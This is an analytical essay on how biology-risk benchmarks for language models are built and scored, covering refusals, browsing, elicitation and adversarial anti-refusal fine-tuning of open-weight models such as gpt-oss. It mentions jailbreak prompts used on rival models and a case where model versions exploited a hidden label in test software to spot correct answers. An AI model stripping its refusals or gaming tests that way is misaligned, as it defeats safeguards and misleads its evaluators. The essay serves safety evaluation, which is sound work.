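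The low guessing rate leaves plenty of room to measure progress. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and finds that the top score on the text-only VCT rose more than fourfold. A score that started at WMDP's 25% guessing rate could not rise that much, because a fourfold increase would already bring it to 100%.

Exact marking can also count an answer as wrong because of its formatting. When Reflection AI ran these tests, its instructions used a dollar sign to show where the chosen letters should go, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The marking program then treated these clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's answers before marking them. Meta had a similar problem with Llama 4 Maverick and its own model, and used a language model to extract the intended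 choices.

### Four versions of the virology test

Published reports contain scores from at least four sets of virology questions, sometimes under similar names.

| Question set | Number of questions | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's older virology set | 350, for models that can read images | 40% |
| Full VCT | 322, of which 221 have images | 22.1% |
| Text-only part of the VCT | 101 | about 22%, taken from the full test |
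| Text-only part of VCT-v2 | 107 | 21.1% |

The older set also came from SecureBio. The VCT is the updated version that Wallace and colleagues switched to after the outside review. OpenAI still included the older set in the gpt-oss model card, where every model scored above the human average of 40%. A reader who confused the two versions could misjudge a result. For example, o3's 43.8% on the VCT is about twice the score of the VCT's own experts, but it would look only slightly better than a typical expert's score if compared with the older human average.

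SecureBio released VCT-v2 in July 2026. It has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as more resistant to shortcuts, which are also a problem in WMDP-Bio. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts did not greatly inflate its score on the original VCT. This is somewhat reassuring about the older results, but GPT-6.2 Astra is a very strong model. A weaker model might depend more on shortcuts, and adversarial fine-tuning might teach it new ones. The best check would be to run the same fine-tuned model on both versions.

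### What a text-only score leaves out

gpt-oss cannot read images, so Wallace and colleagues gave every model only the 101 text questions. This kept the comparison between models fair, but it left out more than two thirds of the test.

Those missing questions cover an important part of laboratory work, because scientists often judge an experiment by looking at it, and the result may be ambiguous. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account of the VCT recalls showing colleagues pictures of cells and gels when asking for advice. A model without vision cannot help interpret such pictures, and OpenAI lists this among the limits on what gpt-oss could do in a laboratory.

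Text-only questions may also be easier, in a way the scores don't show, because the question writer has already looked at the result and described it. In the yoghurt example, a cook given a photograph of the failed batch would have to notice whether it was thin, lumpy or separated. A written question has to use one of those words, and choosing the right one is part of the diagnosis. An expert can describe the batch for a text-only model, but a novice might not know what to look for.

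The lack of vision may not be a lasting safeguard, because a user could show the picture to another model that reads images and pass its description to the text-only model. A text-only score measures what one model can do when someone else supplies the observation. Its main weakness as evidence about misuse is that it does not measure how well a novice or a second model would supply that observation.

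The missing images also complicate comparison with the experts. Meta, like Wallace and colleagues, compared text-only model scores with an expert score from the full test. The experts might have scored differently on the text questions alone. The later expert score of 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT-v2 suggests that the difference is small, although VCT-v2's text-only part uses different questions.

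### How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did

Wallace and colleagues ran the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on all four SecureBio tests. On average it scored about the same as o3, and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. It also beat R1-0528 without a browser.

The fine-tuned model did better against o3 on SecureBio's tests than on OpenAI's own four biology tests, where it beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the other three. The kind of task may partly explain the difference. Two of OpenAI's tests involve finding errors in protocols, the fine-tuned model's weakest skill. SecureBio's tests cover protocols too, but they also draw on broad knowledge.

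OpenAI's model card gives a less favourable summary, in which SecureBio found the fine-tuned model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. The two statements can both be true, because that assessment went beyond the four tests to include long written design tasks, computer-based tasks in which the model worked as an agent, and open-ended questioning by experts. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on short questions but evidently not in longer work. The longer tasks are probably the better guide to how much a model could help someone through a whole project.

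The lead of three to five points over DeepSeek's model is not much larger than what chance could produce. If the HPCT had about 100 questions in 2025, as it does now, an equally weighted average of the four tests would have a margin of error of nearly five points either way for each model. The comparison between the models is somewhat more precise than that because they answered the same questions. By the earlier arithmetic, the lead would amount to only one or two points of accuracy on each statement of a multiple-response question.

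This comparison is fairer than OpenAI's own tests because DeepSeek's model had a browser, which it lacked in those tests. It still had no adversarial fine-tuning, however, and the model card mentions some uncertainty about its browsing set-up. Treating both models the same way might have narrowed or closed the gap.

Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late to be included in the four tests. SecureBio's results therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was not a large advance over DeepSeek's model, but they cannot show how it compared with all the open models available when OpenAI released it.

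### Meta's scores for released models

Meta's May 2026 report gives scores on three of the four tests for released models without adversarial fine-tuning. The figures below are percentages of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals. The VCT column covers the 101 text-only questions.

| Model | VCT | HPCT | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 47.4 ± 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 41.8 ± 6.7 |
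| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 38.5 ± 6.8 |
| Code World Model | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 32.7 ± 5.8 |
| Human experts | 22.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 |

The released gpt-oss-120b scored almost twice as high as the experts on the VCT and well above them on the other two tests. It therefore outscored the experts without the adversarial fine-tuning it had needed to do so on the Gryphon questions. Code World Model scored about the same as the experts.

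Llama 4 Maverick tied with gpt-oss-120b on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b scored highest on all three of these tests, as it did on BioLP-Bench. It leads Maverick by 13 points on the VCT, though the intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

### Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has newer results for all four tests. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, has about 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them at a time. Its licence lets anyone modify it. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models, running each test three times without tools.

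| Test | Beam | Expert figure | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-v2, text only | 52.0% | 21.1% | tied for 3rd |
| HPCT | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |
| MBCT | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| WCB | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |

Beam ranked first on the HPCT but in the lower half on the MBCT and WCB. A report that gave only one of these rankings could make Beam look like the leader in biology or like a middling model. Only one point separated the top five models on the HPCT, and the lowest score among the 13 models was 48.3%, about the same as the best score in Meta's report six months earlier.

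The difference between Beam's 52.0% and gpt-oss-120b's 40.7% does not measure progress, because Reflection AI's report used VCT-v2 and Meta's used the original VCT. Each developer also chose its own settings. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores from its own tests, which is a safer basis for comparing models from different developers because it runs all models with identical configurations.

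A further complication is that language models marked the WCB answers. Reflection AI used the majority decision of three open models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. All three were also among the models under test, so each helped to mark its own answers. The other two could outvote it, which limits the problem, but using graders from outside the comparison would have avoided it.

Reflection AI's biology section reports no adversarially fine-tuned version of Beam, even though the company lists further fine-tuning among the model's intended uses. Removing refusals alone might not change the WCB result much. Refusals made up 4.9% of Beam's WCB answers, and excluding them raises its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. On the other three tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers without reporting them separately, so the possible gain there is unclear. The results also don't show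 what specialist training or a browser would add.

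## Unpublished tests of tacit laboratory knowledge

OpenAI and Meta also test models on biology questions that they commissioned and do not publish. Many of these questions concern tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers learn by doing and seldom write down. OpenAI ran three such tests on the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. Two, one multiple-choice and one long-form, came from its work with Gryphon Scientific. The third was TroubleshootingBench, the set of unpublished protocols that OpenAI added after outside reviewers criticised its method.

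### Why tacit knowledge matters

Laboratory protocols have gaps similar to those in recipes. In a yoghurt recipe, the cook lets the milk cool until lukewarm. Someone who has made yoghurt many times can judge this by touching the pan, and knows that the milk cools sooner at the edge than in the middle. Recipe writers often leave such details out because they no longer think about them. Researchers usually fill the gaps in protocols by watching colleagues and by failing a few times.

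OpenAI hypothesises in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It chose its tests for the High threshold on that basis. The hypothesis is plausible, but the tests cannot confirm it. If novices mostly failed for some other reason, such as being unable to get materials, a model could score very well on the tests and add little danger.

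Written tests of tacit knowledge are also limited to know-how that someone has managed to write down. A scientist who writes a question about a failed experiment, for example, has to put the decisive detail into words. The tests therefore leave out skills such as a steady hand or an eye for healthy cells.

A written test misses skills that nobody can put into words. This matters less than it might seem, because a language model also helps people mostly through words and would have trouble teaching those skills. The test can still cover what an experienced colleague could explain over the phone, which a model might explain instead. But a model can also ask the user questions and respond after each failed attempt, and a single written question does not measure how well it does this.

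Low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones. A model that can't solve a problem an expert has described clearly is unlikely to help a novice who describes it badly. Wallace and colleagues similarly treat a poor score on their cybersecurity tests as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but don't treat a good score as proof of High capability. In biology, a high score doesn't show whether a novice could carry out the model's advice.

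OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which the model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that ordinary laboratory work produces.

### The Gryphon multiple-choice set

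The Gryphon multiple-choice set has 60 questions with four options each. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and concentrate on points where a lack of practical know-how would hold someone back. To answer the tacit knowledge questions, an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure should know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

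In August 2025, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores. None scored above 80%, which is what the experts would score as a group if they gave their most common answer to each question. Wallace and colleagues found that Kimi K2, an open model they had not fine-tuned, did about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

In OpenAI's paper, Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, but in OpenAI's model card o3 scored higher. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released version, so the scores are not exactly comparable. One point is also less than a single question is worth in a set of 60, and a score of 70% on a set that small has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

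These are high scores for questions whose answers are supposed to be almost impossible to look up. The models are unlikely to have memorised the questions, because OpenAI and Gryphon never published them. Some of the answers may be in print, or a model may be able to work them out from general principles. The multiple-choice format also helps, since a model that can rule out two options has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two. In WMDP, models could often pick the right option without seeing the question. Outsiders cannot check whether the Gryphon questions have the same weakness.

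Wallace and colleagues also ran the model several times on each question and took its most common answer, but this did not raise the score. Pooling had worked well for the experts, whose collective score of 80% was far above what most of them scored alone. Experts with different experience make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a vote. The model probably made much the same mistakes on every run, so a vote could not correct them.

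### Long answers marked by a model

The long-form Gryphon set covers the same five stages, but the model has to write a full answer. The questions deal directly with sensitive information, so unlike ProtocolQA, this set is not a proxy test. OpenAI worked with Gryphon on it because the consultancy had experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work.

Each question has a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer should contain, and a second language model grades the answers against it. As the grader, OpenAI used a version of o1-preview from before it added safety measures, presumably so that the grader would not refuse to handle the material. A biosecurity expert checked the grades, and OpenAI then adjusted the rubric and the grader, but it gives no figure for how closely the expert and the grader agreed.

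Suppose the question is how to make yoghurt, and the rubric gives one point each for heating the milk, cooling it, adding live yoghurt and keeping the mixture warm. An answer that includes all four steps but says to cool the milk only to 70°C would get full marks from a lenient marker, even though milk that hot would kill the bacteria. A better rubric would specify the temperature, but its writer would have to foresee the mistake. An answer could also list several temperatures, including the right one, and get the point without helping the cook much.

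Human markers face these problems too, and a model is far quicker. Wallace and colleagues tracked the long-form score throughout fine-tuning, which meant repeatedly marking new sets of answers, and few experts would have had time for that. But speed doesn't correct a bias: if the model gives long answers undeservedly high marks, for example, it will do so every time, and repeating the test will make the inflated score look more reliable.

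The experts scored only about 20% on this set, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat them. This low score suggests that the rubrics require more than an expert would normally write down. A model that writes at length about everything it knows may therefore have an advantage that has little to do with better judgement.

The set also separated models poorly. The difference between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the three other open models was within the margin of error, although OpenAI had not fine-tuned the others and had used jailbreak prompts to get answers from them. OpenAI concluded that all of them seemed able to bring together relevant information for every stage. By September 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the long-form set among its tests for the High threshold. All four tests on that list concern laboratory skills.

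### How TroubleshootingBench differs from ProtocolQA

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write up protocols they had used themselves, with every step, reagent and piece of equipment. If a protocol drew on a publication, at least several steps had to differ significantly from the original. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question is built around a mistake in carrying out a step. It describes the failed result, and the model has to explain in a short answer what went wrong. Wallace and colleagues report that the scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, of which 52 remained after other experts checked them.

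ProtocolQA uses published protocols and what OpenAI calls "egregious" errors, such as the missing cooling step in the yoghurt recipe. A TroubleshootingBench question might keep the cooling step but have the cook measure the temperature at the edge of the pan while the milk in the middle is still too hot. The recipe is complete, so comparing it with a published version would not help much, and the model has to infer how a person might carry out a correct instruction badly.

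This makes TroubleshootingBench the better test of tacit knowledge, and it is harder to pass from memory. It still depends on what the scientists could put into words. Also, if a scientist made some changes to a published protocol only for the test, nobody may have tried the new version in a laboratory, and the reviewers would have had to judge from the text whether it worked.

The complete set has 156 questions, but OpenAI scored the experts and the models on only 52, one from each protocol. This keeps a model from missing three questions because it doesn't know one protocol, but it also makes the result less precise. The indicative threshold of 36.4% is about 19 correct answers, and a score near it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

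OpenAI found that o3 did best and that every model scored below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues report that, among the open models, both the original and the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored significantly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2.

The lead gpt-oss had on TroubleshootingBench deserves more weight than OpenAI gave it in concluding that the model added little marginal risk. At least one other open model came close to gpt-oss on the Gryphon sets and ProtocolQA, but on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's newest test and the one most closely aimed at practical know-how, gpt-oss had a significant lead even without adversarial fine-tuning. Summarizing all four tests makes the evidence on marginal risk look less mixed than it was. OpenAI's conclusion about absolute risk is easier to defend, because no model reached the expert mark.

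### Scores in September 2026

GPT-6 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better on TroubleshootingBench. The model refused to answer many questions, so OpenAI gives two scores for each test. One counts refusals as wrong, and the other counts them as right, which gives an upper bound.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
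|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon multiple-choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

On the Gryphon set, these percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. The model was right on 86% of the questions it answered, which is above the threshold even without credit for refusals. The questions it refused may have been harder, so its accuracy might have been lower if it had answered every question. Because the model gave only six wrong answers, the set can measure very little further improvement, and OpenAI is considering retiring it.

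OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench as well, because it may be approaching saturation. That is surprising, because even the upper bound leaves more than a third of the questions wrong. Those questions may be very hard, or they may have faulty answers or ambiguous descriptions. Someone would have to read them to find out. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October, still includes the test in the assessment of a later model.

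GPT-6 Astra's score of 41.4% on ProtocolQA is surprisingly low. It scored higher on TroubleshootingBench, which seems to be the harder test, judging by the experts' marks. Its ProtocolQA score is also below the experts' median of 42%, which o3 had failed to reach more than a year earlier. A much stronger model should find gross errors in published protocols fairly easily. ProtocolQA's questions or marking may be holding scores down. If so, a model's failure to reach 54% is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

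Developers can also raise a model's scores on such tests while training it for ordinary science. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised for biology, matched or beat the general-purpose GPT-5.5 on every test it compared, including TroubleshootingBench, except for one virology test. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on creating biological threats.

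### Meta's private sets

Meta built its private tests, the BioKnowledge Proxy and the BioProtocol Proxy, with the consultancy Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, the experts identified the laboratory work needed with dangerous organisms or toxins. They then chose less harmful agents with similar properties and wrote questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. This keeps the questions relevant to the threat without asking the model for help with the dangerous agents.

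For the BioProtocol Proxy, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms and wrote 60 complete protocols, including variants for different methods and conditions. Meta turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. The model must predict or correct a sequence of steps, or identify a missing step.

The four open-weight models that Meta compared, all without adversarial fine-tuning, scored close together on the BioProtocol Proxy. Qwen3-Coder scored 51.0%, gpt-oss-120b 50.3%, Llama 4 Maverick 46.0% and Code World Model 43.6%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. On the public BioLP-Bench, which also involves faulty protocols, gpt-oss-120b scored twice as high as Qwen3-Coder. The BioProtocol Proxy's multiple-choice format, which BioLP-Bench doesn't use, may explain part of the difference.

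Meta's results can show that Code World Model is no better than other open models, which was the main purpose of the assessment. Because Meta gives no human scores for either private set, the results cannot be used to compare any of the models with an expert.

### Checking a private test

Secrecy keeps the questions out of other developers' training data and sensitive material out of circulation. But outsiders then have to trust that the questions are sound and the scores are accurate.

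OpenAI retired another private test, on protein binding, partly because some versions of its model had found a label in the test software showing that only one of the five candidates in each task was correct, which they were not supposed to know. OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts of the model's work. Someone who saw only the final percentages could not have noticed it. Closer checking, which METR had asked for, also revealed the faults in OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores.

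Other researchers cannot use a private test on their own models. A team that adversarially fine-tunes a new open-weight model can run ProtocolQA or WMDP on it but not TroubleshootingBench, so it cannot compare its result with OpenAI's 36.4% threshold. Open weights help a little, because anyone with a private test can run it on gpt-oss-120b, as Meta did, and use the published model as a common reference point. They cannot do this with the adversarially fine-tuned version, which OpenAI never released.

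Developers can show outsiders some of the material in confidence. OpenAI gave the reviewers of the gpt-oss experiment an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, methods and tools, and held a one-hour question session with them. This was enough for useful criticism, but checking the answer key or re-marking a sample of answers would take much more access and time.

An outside organisation can also run its own tests on the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out that model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose the methods. Testers can have little time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio still found a weakness in the model's refusals, and OpenAI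 supplied a corrected version.

Such testing checks the developer's conclusions about the model, but not the quality of the developer's questions. Results can be compared more directly when both parties use the same test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI measured a score of 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio measured 57.8% for a pre-release version, excluding the questions it refused. Despite these differences, a serious mistake in either run would probably have produced a larger gap.

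OpenAI's newer Bio-Probe might eventually be easier to check. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The experiment's result determines the correct answer, so the test does not rely on an expert's memory or on a model to grade responses. If the academics later publish their results, outsiders could compare them with OpenAI's answer key. But 21 results are too few to measure modest differences between models.

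## How refusals, web access and unequal effort change a score

The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. A comparison can also be distorted when only some models have a browser or extra training in the subject, and OpenAI's main comparison of open-weight models had both differences.

### Counting refused questions

An evaluator can count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out. SecureBio leaves refusals out and calls the result a refusal-corrected score. If a model refuses a share r of the questions, its corrected score is its raw score divided by 1 − r.

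Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 45 right. Model B declines 40, answers 60 and gets 36 right. A leads by 45% to 36% if refusals count as wrong, but B leads by 60% to 45% if they are left out. Neither score shows how B would do if it answered every question, because it may have declined the hardest ones. If it got only 8 of those 40 right, it would score 44%, just behind A.

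Leaving out refusals raised Beam's score on World-Class Biology by only two points but moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 models. Reflection AI warns that scores corrected this way may be based on different questions for different models.

The correction is least reliable when a model refuses most of a test. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents on DNA design and laboratory automation. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect corrected score on one design task, although it refused more than half the attempts. *ABC-Bench* marks such results as low-confidence. On another task, three closed models refused every attempt, so there were no answers to score.

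The released gpt-oss gave no answers that could be scored on the long-form questions, so correcting for refusals would not have helped. Anti-refusal training does help, because the model then attempts every question. METR had asked OpenAI to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability, and OpenAI published results for a version with anti-refusal training alone. The difference between this version's scores and the released model's shows how much ability the refusals were hiding. For the other open models, Wallace and colleagues relied on jailbreak prompts and rejection sampling (drawing several answers and discarding the refusals). Jailbreak prompts may make the answers worse, which would put those models at a disadvantage.

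Refusals matter much less on harmless-looking proxy tests. In Meta's evaluation, gpt-oss-120b refused no questions on ProtocolQA or SecureBio's three tests. Its highest refusal rate in biology was 3.75%, on the single-answer part of the BioKnowledge Proxy. If Meta counted those refusals as wrong, excluding them would raise the score from 76.5% to about 79.5%. Open models' refusal rates differ far more on openly dangerous requests. On SecureBio's BioTIER, Reflection AI found that Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. Raw scores on such questions would make models that refuse more often look less knowledgeable.

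Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI counted only explicit statements of unwillingness. For BioTIER, it also counted answers that replaced the requested information with general background. The same vague answer could therefore be marked wrong on World-Class Biology and counted as a refusal on BioTIER.

How refusals should be counted depends on who will use the model. For a closed model, a raw score with all safeguards on is closer to the help an ordinary user would get. SecureBio cautions that its corrected scores do not measure that help. It tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same weights but different safeguards, and all scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test after correction. For an open-weight model, whose users can remove the refusals, a score from a version with anti-refusal training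 is more relevant.

An attacker could also use a closed model and turn to an open one only for the questions the closed one refuses. A reviewer of the gpt-oss experiment proposed a combined score to measure this. OpenAI declined, saying that its closed models already answered the harmless proxy questions, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle how much an unrestricted open model would add for someone who already has a stronger closed one.

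### What the browser adds

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in biology came from anti-refusal training and the browser, and their cybersecurity experiment provides a rough check on this. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing hardly helped. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. With little to gain from either source, further training raised scores on the professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error.

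A browser supplies information from outside the weights, so the higher capability ceiling OpenAI measured after fine-tuning reflects the model and its browser together. Measuring both is sensible because an attacker can use the web too, but another open model might gain as much from a browser.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web, and an attacker who connects a browser to another model gets the tool without that training. To estimate how much browsing could help a rival model, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that public statements suggest was built on DeepSeek R1. The product is only a rough substitute, because the researchers did not control how Perplexity had adapted the model.

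A browser also makes a score harder to reproduce, since web pages change and testers have to block sites that hold the answers. Meta notes that high-quality tools may also mask differences between models. If every model can retrieve the papers that contain the answers, two models might get the same score even if one knows far more of the answers than the other.

### Repeated attempts, prompts and reasoning effort

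Voting over repeated attempts did not raise the fine-tuned model's score on the Gryphon multiple-choice questions. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 40% chance in the other half, and always gives the same wrong answer when it misses a given question. A vote over five attempts raises its accuracy to 68% on the easier half and lowers it to 32% on the harder half, so its average score stays at 50%.

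An attacker who can recognise a good answer needs only one among several attempts, not a majority. If a model is right in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A cook can try three suggested fixes for runny yoghurt and see which one works, but testing each suggestion in biology may take weeks in a laboratory, so the benefit depends on how easily the attacker can check an answer.

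Beam's results on two *ABC-Bench* tasks show how large the difference can be. On the first, a DNA-design task that a program can check, Reflection AI found that Beam succeeded in 82.1% of completed attempts but solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. On the second, a harder task, its average score was 27.9%, while the average of its best score on each problem was 51.6%. Beam ranked eleventh of 13 models by average score and fifth by best score. The failure of voting on the Gryphon set is therefore poor evidence that repeated attempts are useless in general. METR had asked for plots of score against number of attempts, but OpenAI published one for only one biology test. OpenAI also rejected a reviewer's proposal to use the best of several attempts in all its evaluations, because it expected little further gain.

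The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's question, also affects a model's score. Meta tested Code World Model with six system prompt settings. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 28.9 | 34.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 28.8 | 32.3 |
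| ProtocolQA | 48.6 | 53.1 |

Leaving out the system prompt gave the best or joint-best result on all four tests except the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. A long prompt telling the model to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts did worse than no prompt on all four. Some of this variation may be chance, but the range of about four to five points is similar to the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead of three to five points over DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests.

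Reasoning effort can make a larger difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has settings that control how long it reasons before answering. On a general test of graduate-level science, OpenAI measured 67.1% at the lowest setting and 80.1% at the highest, both without tools. A tester who left the model on its lowest setting would underestimate it by 13 points on that test.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about one test configuration unless it states how the testers elicited that capability. It cites work by METR on certain agent tasks, where changing the elicitation affected results much more than switching model versions.

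### Unequal effort across models

OpenAI gave the models in its main biology comparison different amounts of help.

| Model | Browser | How OpenAI dealt with refusals | Extra biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Anti-refusal training | Yes |
| o3 | Yes | "Helpful-only" version | No |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | No | Jailbreak prompts | No |

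Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the three Chinese models could do in the worst case. They did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model. They argue that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so if a rival still did better, they could be more confident that it was more capable.

An attacker can always skip fine-tuning that doesn't help, so a rival model's score without fine-tuning is a minimum for what an attacker could get from it. Kimi K2 did about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on the Gryphon multiple-choice questions, so the unequal treatment strengthened the conclusion that gpt-oss added little there. Similarly, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests, despite having extra biology training that o3 lacked.

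The same asymmetry weakens any claim that gpt-oss was the best open model for biology. Even its clearest lead, on TroubleshootingBench, is uncertain. The original gpt-oss also led on that test, but OpenAI's model card says gpt-oss had a browser both before and after fine-tuning. A browser should help less with protocols that are not online, though it can still find general advice. When Wallace and colleagues tested the released gpt-oss without a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

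The argument for low marginal risk also assumes that OpenAI came close to the highest score gpt-oss can reach. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 70% and an unmodified rival scores 67%. If 70% is the most that gpt-oss can do, its true lead is three points at most, and fine-tuning the rival could only reduce it. But if better methods would bring gpt-oss to 80% and the rival to only 72%, the true lead is eight points. Wallace and colleagues note that models might differ in how easy they are to fine-tune, which their scores do not measure.

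OpenAI did not measure how capable Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking would become after the same adversarial fine-tuning, so gpt-oss's small lead over other open models does not mean that those models are safe. gpt-oss may have added little risk because it was weak, or because the models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

### How far OpenAI may have missed the ceiling

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats the worst case for a model with weights θ as the highest score M_f(a(θ)) over every attack a that the attacker has the resources to run and every test format f. A tester can try only some attacks and formats, so the best score found will be at or below the true maximum, apart from chance variation.

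Wallace and colleagues say the scores might have been raised further by collecting training data on more of the relevant skills, splitting a task among several copies of a model, giving them specialist software, combining answers from different models or using another model to pick the best one. An attacker might also resume the model's general training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. This supports OpenAI's concern, but protein models differ from language models, so the finding doesn't show how much gpt-oss would gain.

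Outside review could correct only some of these shortcomings. OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It adopted five of METR's seven recommendations about elicitation.

A small change in procedure can reveal ability that a test has missed. Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini to write programs for a laboratory robot. When a person returned the error messages until each program ran, all three experiments succeeded, a higher success rate than in the simulated test. The researchers suspect that in the simulation the model did not always check its work, although it had the software to do so. An attacker would naturally supply this kind of feedback, but a test that accepts a single answer leaves it out.

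Testers have no obvious point at which to stop trying to improve a model's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that they can always find some way to improve it, and suggests matching the effort of a motivated bad actor. It cites a cybersecurity case where tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved results on one benchmark by up to 20 times. METR points out that OpenAI's assumed attacker does not cover, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

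## Fine-tuning data that resembles the test

METR urged OpenAI to train gpt-oss on biology data more like ProtocolQA before scoring it on ProtocolQA. An attacker has no reason to avoid such data, so a tester who avoids it may underestimate what the attacker could achieve. In ordinary machine-learning research, such training would be bad practice, because a model can learn the patterns of a test and score higher without getting better at the skill. A higher score after this training could therefore reflect real ability or familiarity with the test, and the score alone does not show which.

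### What OpenAI trained on and what it scored

Wallace and colleagues took training material from four public benchmarks: the biology questions in GPQA (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science), WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios, and BioLP-Bench. They added several internal sets, including a tacit-knowledge brainstorming set that OpenAI had made with Gryphon Scientific, and multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry. In early experiments, the model trailed the experts most at finding errors in protocols, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to identify them. The rest of the training data consisted of anti-refusal data and web-research tasks from the training of OpenAI's Deep Research product.

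The table compares the main sources with the OpenAI tests they most resemble.

| Training source | Closest scored test | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic protocol errors | ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench | Same task, and possibly some of ProtocolQA's published protocols |
| BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench | Same task |
| Cloning Scenarios | ProtocolQA | Same authors, different task |
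| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | Both Gryphon tests | Same source and subject |
| WMDP and GPQA biology | Gryphon multiple-choice | Same four-option format |
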